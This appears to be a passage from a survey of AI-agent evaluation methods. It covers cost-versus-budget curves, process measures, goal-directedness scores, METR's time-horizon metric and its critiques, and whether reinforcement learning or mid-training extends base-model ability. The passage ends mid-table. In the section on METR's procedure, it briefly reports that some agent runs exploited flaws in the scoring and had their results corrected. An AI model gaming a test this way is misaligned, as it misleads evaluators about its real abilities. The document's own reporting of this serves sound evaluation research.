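Some agents use a larger token budget without scoring much better. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, but a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. Testers can learn this only by trying several limits, which is a good reason to publish a curve of score against budget.

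METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, lists several ways to summarise a curve of score against budget. Testers can report the score at a fixed budget, the score where the curve levels off, or the budget needed to reach a chosen score. They can also divide the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. An agent that costs $1 per run and succeeds half the time costs $2 per success, while one that costs $3 and succeeds 90% of the time costs $3.33. The first agent is cheaper per success, but it is the better choice only if failures are easy to spot and do no harm.

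Srinivasan and Menzies found a case where the choice between accuracy and cost is much less clear. On 48 software tasks, the most accurate agent cost $170.78, and one costing $34.16 scored 14.6 points lower. The gap wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for the many pairs they compared, but 48 tasks are too few to tell whether it is real. A real difference of that size could easily be worth the extra money. Published costs can also be misleading. One run listed at $489.29 came to $41.76 when they recalculated it, because of inconsistent accounting for cached input, which providers store and charge less to reuse.

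### Measures of the process

Two agents can fail equally often for different reasons, so researchers also measure what agents do during a run. Qin and colleagues checked whether each tool call was valid, whether the agent tested its work, and whether it made another valid edit after a failed test. They also counted runs that ended without any change to the code, called empty patches. The table compares two base models with their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified.

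| Share of runs | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested its work | 85.9% | 96.8% | 76.8% | 99.8% |
| Valid edit after a failed test | 31.8% | 63.8% | 28.3% | 57.3% |
| Explicitly submitted | 20.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 89.0% |
| Empty patch | 22.6% | 13.0% | 34.7% | 1.6% |

Both base models usually ran tests, but they were much worse at acting on a failure and at finishing. MiMo's base version often kept exploring the code without changing it. The base and post-trained models used different scaffolds, so post-training may not explain all the difference.

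An agent can have good habits, such as making valid tool calls, and still fail at its task. Qin and colleagues saw valid tool calls rise from 79.8% to 97.1% between two early stages of training another model, yet the later version still solved only about a tenth of the tasks. An agent can also succeed without good habits, for example by fixing an obvious bug without testing anything. Measures of these habits are most useful for explaining a score. For example, a developer can use them to see that a model needs more practice at recovering from errors.

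Another way to study recovery is to cause the errors deliberately. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with 20% probability and compared accuracy with and without the faults. Most models coped well. Surprisingly, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning was a bigger problem for many of them.

### Goal-directedness

An agent may also fail because it doesn't fully use an ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as

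GD = (actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result)

The predicted result is what the model would achieve if it used its component abilities fully. A GD of 1 means that it used them fully, and a GD of 0 means that it did no better than random choices.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could from a set of three, four or five simulated blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. The researchers first had the model only measure blocks and recorded the errors in its final estimates. They then simulated the whole task thousands of times, adding errors of that size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers was the predicted result. In an invented example, if random towers average 15 cm, the prediction is 18 cm and the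 model's towers average 17 cm, its GD is 2/3.

Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and building the towers despite distractions and actions that sometimes went wrong. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once.

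GD scores differed from ordinary task scores. No model was perfect at planning and building the two towers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their separate abilities predicted. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower to instructions, yet no better than the others at the whole task, so its GD was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that GD measures something fairly stable. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't close the gap.

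It's less certain that the gap reflects a lack of effort, because a model might be good at each part but lack the ability to combine them. The researchers read the logs and found that the models nearly always understood the right approach, although on some tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their work short, which conflicts with measuring carefully. The models were clearly able to take the extra measurements, so on the tower task they seem to have had the ability but not used it.

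The scores are out of date. All eight models are from early 2025 or before. The team left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before acting, because these models often invented the environment's replies. The method could still be useful for newer agents on any task that researchers can split into separately testable parts.

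## What does a time horizon measure?

A percentage score depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored lower on version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench than on version 2.1. A model from 2020 would score about zero on both, so neither version can show how much agents have improved since then. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scale that could cover the whole period. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it has a given chance of completing, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a person. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

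### From human times to a horizon

The first version used 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single decisions that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of programming, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people from a minute to about 30 hours. The last seven were eight-hour research problems from RE-Bench. A program scores every task.

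| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script out of four files | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Infer from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write the program | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster, using graphics chips | 8 hours |

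METR first hires skilled people to do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and try to finish as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. Kwa and colleagues at METR used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

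Next, METR runs the agent several times on every task. The original study used about eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR now does six, according to its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Reviewers look for runs that exploited a flaw in the scoring and correct those runs' results.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures:

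P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is the standard model of ability from the first section, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Each doubling in length therefore adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from one day to two.

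The same curve gives the 80% horizon. If P is 0.8, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.386. Solving for t gives

t₈₀ = h / 2^(1.386/β)

With a slope of 0.7 per doubling, the 80% point is about 1.98 doublings (1.386/0.7) below the 50% point. An agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of about 2 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6.

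However, the 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. METR (2026) points out that this curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. Suppose the agent above gets better at very long tasks and no worse at short ones. The fitted curve becomes flatter, perhaps with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.5. Its 80% horizon would then fall from 2 hours to about 1.5, even though the agent had only improved.

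The logistic curve is also a choice of convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles and compares the logistic curve with an exponential one, in which every extra minute of human time carries the same risk of failure. The two curves give similar horizons and much the same ranking of models. By the exponential formula, a 50% horizon of 8 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 2.6 hours instead of 2. The choice of curve matters more at very high success rates, where there is little data. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

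### What an eight-hour horizon means

A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go. Many small tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

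A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, so a model may reliably complete some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. METR looked at the results of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

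Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If success depended only on how long a task takes a human, a system's runs at a given task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The real figure is 83%. Something other than length must make some tasks much harder for a particular agent, so a user whose agent has just failed shouldn't expect an even chance on the next try.

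An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do a day's work in any job. METR times people who are new to each task, like a freelancer or a new employee. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Eight hours of a contractor's time might therefore correspond to 27 to 96 minutes of a maintainer's. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score, and the tasks used to measure the horizon are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

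### From minutes to a working week

In March 2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table gives METR's estimates for five models, in minutes.

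| Model | Released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval for 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 (95% interval 107 to 161). For all models since 2019, it stayed at about 196 days, but that calculation still used the old estimates for the earliest models. METR attributes most of the changes in individual models' horizons to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small part to a new scaffold.

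In March 2026, METR (2026) also reported that it had corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the later figures in the table are probably somewhat too high. METR noted that choices about how to fit the curves matter more as agents solve more of the tasks.

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that an agent usually fails as well as tasks that it usually solves. When an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the results put a lower limit on its horizon but hardly any upper limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

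METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that require judgement. Models did much worse on the tasks that require judgement. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

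A doubling time of 3.6 months means the time horizon grows roughly tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, but the original paper found seven. Four months is close to METR's later estimate for models released since 2023.

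Progress has been faster than METR's researchers expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, or one working week. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. A horizon that starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months would reach one month by the middle of 2027.

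That date assumes that the working week and the doubling time are both about right. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 12 times the lower end, and the new tasks would have to give a much narrower interval to distinguish a 40-hour horizon from a 20-hour one.

### Errors in human times

METR treats the human time for each task as if it were known exactly, even when it is an estimate. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest.

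*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to see how much this matters. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times made the intervals around the horizons 14% wider. This increase is modest because random errors on different tasks partly cancel out. An error in the same direction on every task would affect the horizons more. If METR's times were all off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

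The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Part of the reason is that if every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every agent's horizon, and the line on the chart moves up without getting steeper. Kwa and colleagues defend their forecast with a similar argument, saying it would hold even if the absolute horizons were wrong by a factor of 10. A tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings, which would shift a predicted date by about two years at the original rate, or about one year at the current rate.

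METR's estimates of how long tasks take people could be too low or too high. METR averages only the successful attempts, and in the original data for HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Someone who gave up after six hours would presumably have needed more than six hours to finish, so leaving that attempt out makes the task look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long as a guide to expert work, because the people it hires lack the background that a professional would have in their own job.

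An error that grows with task length is a bigger problem for the trend. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they would be for others. Suppose that whenever the true length of a task doubled, the recorded time rose by only 74% (a factor of 2^0.8). A recorded doubling time of five months would then really be four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias without data on who did which task, and has asked METR for it.

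### Is every doubling the same size?

Even with perfectly accurate human times, doubling the time might not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. They replaced the logarithm of human time in METR's formula with a flexible curve, fitted to the agents' results, that could rise quickly in some places and slowly in others.

The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 25 minutes were barely harder for the agents than tasks that take 3 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

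To check that the extra flexibility wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian grouped similar tasks into 79 families, fitted the curves on about four fifths of the families and predicted the results on the rest. Their method did better than a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these agents fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. GPT-4 started in this range, at 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 60 minutes is about four doublings longer, and three of those doublings lie in the flat part of the curve.

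Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the values on METR's chart, and closer to them than their corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how much more able agents have become, even where its values in minutes are wrong.

A more basic difficulty is that ability has no natural unit. The estimated abilities can be stretched or shifted without changing any prediction, much as temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A steady rise in ability becomes exponential growth only when converted into human time, so whether growth is exponential depends on how a task's difficulty for an AI relates to the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why that relationship should stay the same for longer tasks. If it had another flat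 region between a day and a week, horizons could jump from a day to a week with little improvement in ability. They recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time whenever a benchmark adds longer tasks, which would be especially useful for METR's November update.

METR responds to doubts about the shape of the trend by noting that, for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that many different curves for the chance of success still give an exponential trend in horizons.

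*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four models of progress to the newer data and finds that they fit about equally well but give very different forecasts. It also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. The data are therefore much better evidence that time horizons have grown rapidly so far than that they will reach one month by any particular date.

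Another objection is to the fixed 50% success rate. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so requiring the same rate at every length gets harder to justify as tasks grow. For example, if skilled people succeeded at only 30% of month-long projects and an agent succeeded at 35%, the agent would be better than they are, but its 50% horizon would be less than a month. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for comparing agents with people's actual success rates, and concludes that fixed rates probably understate progress. The horizon in its title is more than 800,000 years, which suggests that this method has problems too. When an agent's success rate falls with task length at nearly the same pace as people's, a small change in either rate can enormously change the task length at which the two rates cross. The post acknowledges that its horizons are quite sensitive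 to the human data.

### The choice of tasks

METR acknowledges that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes. It had no strict rule for choosing the tasks it added in Time Horizon 1.1, and it thinks the new ones probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. This difference was enough to shorten the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

A critic writing for Transformer, a publication about AI, argues more broadly that the similar trends METR has found on other benchmarks don't count as independent confirmation, because many of those benchmarks also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies are training their models hard for all of them. If companies put most of their effort into skills that a program can score, every benchmark that tests such skills would show rapid progress, regardless of progress in other skills.

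Kwa and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. They also repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using programmers' estimates of how long each repair would take, and found an even shorter doubling time. The shorter doubling time may be partly an artefact, because the estimates were for people who already knew the code and may have been too low for the easier repairs.

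These checks are good evidence that the trend isn't limited to METR's tidiest tasks. They don't fully resolve the critic's objection, because even the messier tasks were scored automatically. METR later found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Kwa and colleagues also say their experiments could have missed a meaningfully slower trend on the tasks agents would have to do to replace software engineers.

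## How much of an agent's ability comes from pre-training?

Benchmark scores and time horizons describe finished agents, but a developer has to choose which base model to train further before those scores exist. Testing the base models helps with this choice only if what a model learned in pre-training limits, or at least predicts, what it can do after post-training.

Pre-training alone doesn't determine how well an agent performs. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists three agents that different teams built from the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They score 20.6%, 38.0% and 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified. But in *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) think it unlikely that today's reinforcement learning could turn GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into an advanced reasoner. Researchers disagree about the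 cases between these two.

### The coverage principle

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and the algorithm makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails, they all have the same score and the model learns nothing from that task. With eight attempts per group, a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in 57% of groups. If its chance is one in 10,000, it will do so in fewer than one group in a thousand.

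Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, develop this idea mathematically for a simpler method called Best-of-N, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the best. They define

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

Here x is a task, π is a source of good responses, y is a response drawn from π, and π̂ is the base model. The fraction is how many times more likely π is to give that response than the base model is. Cov_N is the share of responses from π for which this ratio is at least N, so a lower value means better coverage. Suppose a good agent chooses a certain repair 20% of the time and the base model chooses it 0.1% of the time. The ratio is 200, so the base model fails to cover this repair at N = 100 but covers it at N = 1,000.

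Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N falls short of the good source by roughly Cov_N, so good coverage is necessary and sufficient for the method to succeed. For reinforcement learning, they say only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary".

A model's average next-token loss can be a poor guide to its coverage, because coverage depends on the rare cases where the model assigns almost no probability to a good response. In an experiment on graph problems, Chen and colleagues found that average loss kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse.

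Long tasks make coverage harder. If a base model gives each step of a good 30-step run half the probability that a skilled agent does, it is about a billion times less likely to produce the whole run, though other runs may solve the same task. Yet a base model can fail every task and still become a strong agent, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. Yu and colleagues attribute such failures to the difficulty of making one valid tool call after another. If coverage limits what an agent can learn, it must therefore be coverage of individual steps or skills, since post-training can evidently teach a model to combine them.

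### The case that reinforcement learning only sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model can't solve even with hundreds of attempts. They compared four base models, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On all six sets of problems, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows how one 7-billion-parameter model's results changed during training, on olympiad-level problems that it hadn't trained on.

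| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23. Since AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, some of these successes could have been lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest correct answers and found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge.

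Wu and colleagues used far more attempts, up to 16,384 per question on some tasks. They mainly tested ProRL, a model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning on varied tasks. Across 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, logic, code and factual knowledge, its second version solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model could solve. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first version got 96% right in one attempt and the starting model got 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. However, the starting model wasn't a true base model, because it had already trained on solutions written by a stronger model.

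Smaller studies support the same conclusion. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a base model at first failed 29 school mathematics problems that it could solve after reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29 without that training. *What Broke & Why* describes a similar check on 30 problems, in which the base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19. Verma's team cancelled a longer training run because of this result.

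An experiment with artificial arithmetic problems suggests a reason. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to reason forwards, backwards or both ways before reinforcement learning began. The models with one strategy levelled off at about 60% and 50% accuracy. The model with both at first chose between them at random, then learned which one suited each kind of problem. Reinforcement learning improved how it chose between strategies it had learned in earlier training.

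There are exceptions, even in mathematics. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems on which the base model failed 256 times became solvable during training. It argues that standard training also keeps training the model on problems it can already solve, which makes its answers less varied and lowers pass@256. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model starts solving new problems. Wu and colleagues also found that ProRL outperformed its starting model on three kinds of puzzle at every number of attempts they tested.

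Part of the disagreement is over what it means for a model to be able to solve a problem. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in the strictest sense reinforcement learning never adds a solution that was impossible before. But if it raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in two, users have gained an ability. Failing 256 times in a row shows only that the chance of success is probably below about 1.2%.

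### Does the limit apply to agents?

Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, code written in a single turn, and questions about images. They left the question open for agents, but suggested that interaction with an environment might let a model exceed the abilities of its base model. Two studies from 2026 support that suggestion.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained agent solved 81 and the starting model solved 77. The agent solved five questions that the starting model had missed, and missed one that the starting model had solved. With a single attempt, the agent did slightly worse than the starting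 model, 33.5% against 36.3%, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics.

Five against one is weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 22% of the time if the two models were equally good. The result was also five against one on questions that needed two independent searches, and the two sets together are more convincing, because the probability falls to about 4%. But if the starting model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, it will still fail 64 times in a row about half the time, so it may have been able to answer some of the "new" questions. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training mostly shifted probability among strategies the model already had.

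The other study, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), has broader evidence. Its team, which is not the one that examined τ-bench, trained agents for tool use, database queries, repeated code revision and FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid safely. On all four tasks the trained agents kept their lead as the number of attempts rose to as many as 128, and they also led on Terminal-Bench. With fewer turns per attempt, the lead disappeared. The table gives pass@8 for an 8-billion-parameter model before and after training with GRPO.

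| Task | Quarter of the turns: before | After | All turns: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| Code revision | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| Tool use | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| Database queries | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

Zhu and colleagues then put a smaller model and its trained version in identical situations in two of the tasks. The trained version chose the better next step in only 46.8% of code-revision cases and 42.8% of FrozenLake cases. But when the researchers introduced an error first, it chose the better step in about two thirds of cases. Continuing from the same errors, it finished 38.5% of the code tasks, compared with 22.9% before training.

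So the training mainly improved recovery. On Terminal-Bench, the starting model assigned the trained agent's individual actions almost as high a probability as its own, but it assigned that agent's successful runs a far lower probability than the trained agent did. This is consistent with small differences at each step multiplying over a long run. The comparison includes the exact wording of the agent's reasoning, so it doesn't show that the starting model lacked other ways to succeed.

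Neither study began with a true base model. Zhai and colleagues used an instruction-trained model, and Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which are normally the names of post-trained models. Both studies tested small models on fairly simple tasks. Still, their results are enough to reject a general rule that reinforcement learning can't take an agent beyond what its starting model can do in about a hundred attempts.

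Post-training also includes distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that distillation did let a model solve more problems at every number of attempts. All three software agents at the start of this section learned from a stronger model. But imitation can also narrow a model's abilities. When Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned their starting model on 200 expert search trajectories, it could no longer solve seven of the two-step questions, though it could solve three new ones. Over 64 attempts at a question, it tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, down from 40.

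Yu and colleagues cite Chen, Yue and Wu as suggesting that the probability a base model gives to good behaviour "bounds post-training gains". The evidence supports the weaker claim that this probability makes some gains much easier than others.

### Adding agents' work to pre-training

If a base model lacks the behaviour that post-training needs, developers can try to add it before post-training begins. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this for AgentFounder, a web-research agent from Alibaba. They argue that post-training an ordinary base model is inefficient because the model has to learn how agents behave while also learning to match expert examples.

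The extra stage is a form of mid-training that starts from Qwen3 base models. It uses about 200 billion tokens of agent and reasoning data, followed by 100 billion tokens of better and longer examples. Some examples begin with facts from web pages and old search results. A language model combines these into a question, then either writes several plans, each with a first tool call, or reasons its way to an answer. Other examples add alternative actions to each step of existing trajectories, so that the model trains on a choice of actions instead of a single path to copy. Making this data requires no tool calls, which keeps it cheap.

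After fine-tuning, the 30-billion-parameter AgentFounder scored 39.9% on BrowseComp, compared with the 30.0% that Su and colleagues list for DeepSeek-V3.1 and the 51.5% they list for OpenAI's Deep Research. The 9.9-point lead over DeepSeek can't all be credited to the new stage, since the two models differ in almost everything else too. AgentFounder's average score also rose steadily as Su and colleagues added more training data.

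A fairer test is to fine-tune a base model that had the extra stage and one that didn't in the same way. Singhal and colleagues did this for two Nemotron models, with mid-training on code and agent trajectories as the extra stage.

| Model | Benchmark | Without mid-training | With mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | SWE-bench Verified | 60.7% | 64.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.8% | 62.8% |
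| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | SWE-bench Pro | 32.0% | 35.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | SWE-bench Verified | 72.9% | 74.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | DeepSWE | 11.7% | 15.7% |

Lightning's pass@3 on SWE-bench Verified also rose, from 72.2% to 75.0%, so it could solve more tasks as well as solving them more reliably. Most of the benefit seems to come from the agent trajectories. In an earlier trial, mid-training without them added less than one point on SWE-bench Verified, while the full mixture added 3.8.

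Better post-training can make up for some of what a base model lacks. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) reports that mid-training a 32-billion-parameter model on code changes added 4.7 points when the fine-tuning set was weak, but only 1.1 points when it was strong. Adding agent trajectories to the mid-training raised the gain with the strong set to 3.1 points.

The benefit also depends on the scaffold. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a shorter mid-training stage barely changed Super's results in OpenHands, NVIDIA's standard scaffold for these tests. Singhal and colleagues found an average gain of 8.6 points on SWE-bench Verified across several scaffolds after about the same amount of mid-training. A developer who tested only in OpenHands would have concluded that the stage hardly mattered.

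### What a base-model test needs

A test of base models can be useful even if pre-training sets no firm limit on ability, as long as the models that start ahead stay ahead after training. A firm limit wouldn't guarantee good predictions either. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement-learning algorithms, and with all of them the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. If pass@256 is the limit, training stops so far below it that a base model with a higher limit may not become a better agent.

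The ranking of base models will hold after post-training only if differences in post-training matter less than differences between the base models. This is doubtful for models from different companies, since three teams starting from the same model got scores ranging from 20.6% to 40.2%. Fine-tuning every base model the same way, as Yu and colleagues did with three of theirs, removes this problem but tests only one way of training them.

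The test also has to give partial credit, because most base models score close to zero on whole tasks. It should ignore faults that post-training repairs easily, such as badly formatted tool calls. Mid-training makes ability harder to measure, since a model that has seen many trajectories may do well on an agentic test simply because it knows the format. In one case, though, the improvement was real. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports that agentic mid-training raised a model's score on APTBench, a test for base models, by more than 6%, and that its scores on most agent benchmarks improved after post-training as well.

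Recovery from errors is harder to test in advance. If reinforcement learning improves it by about the same amount in every model, a single-step test can still rank base models correctly. But if some base models learn to recover much more easily than others, the test will miss a difference that matters more in longer tasks.

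## Can fixed questions show a base model's potential as an agent?

The easiest way to test a base model is to give it a fixed set of questions. Nobody has to set up an environment or a scaffold, every model gets the same text, and a program can mark the answers. Developers already test models this way throughout pre-training, on general knowledge, mathematics and short programs. However, these scores mostly don't show which model would make the best agent.

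### Why ordinary tests predict so little

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. Qin and colleagues, the team behind APTBench, compared base models' MMLU scores with their post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Six base models scored between 86% and 88% on MMLU, but their post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 30 points. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, were no better as predictors. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored below 80% on GSM8K, while those of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 scored above 92%, yet the three post-trained models did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the correlations between five general tests and four agent benchmarks were negative.

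Yu and colleagues made a similar comparison for programming tests, using the ten models from the first section. In HumanEval and MBPP, the model writes a short Python function from a description, and LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests. CRUXEval gives the model a short program and has it predict either the output or an input that would produce a given output. In RepoBench XFirst, the model writes the next line of a file, and that line uses code from another file.

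| Test of the base model | ρ with SWE-bench Verified | ρ with Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
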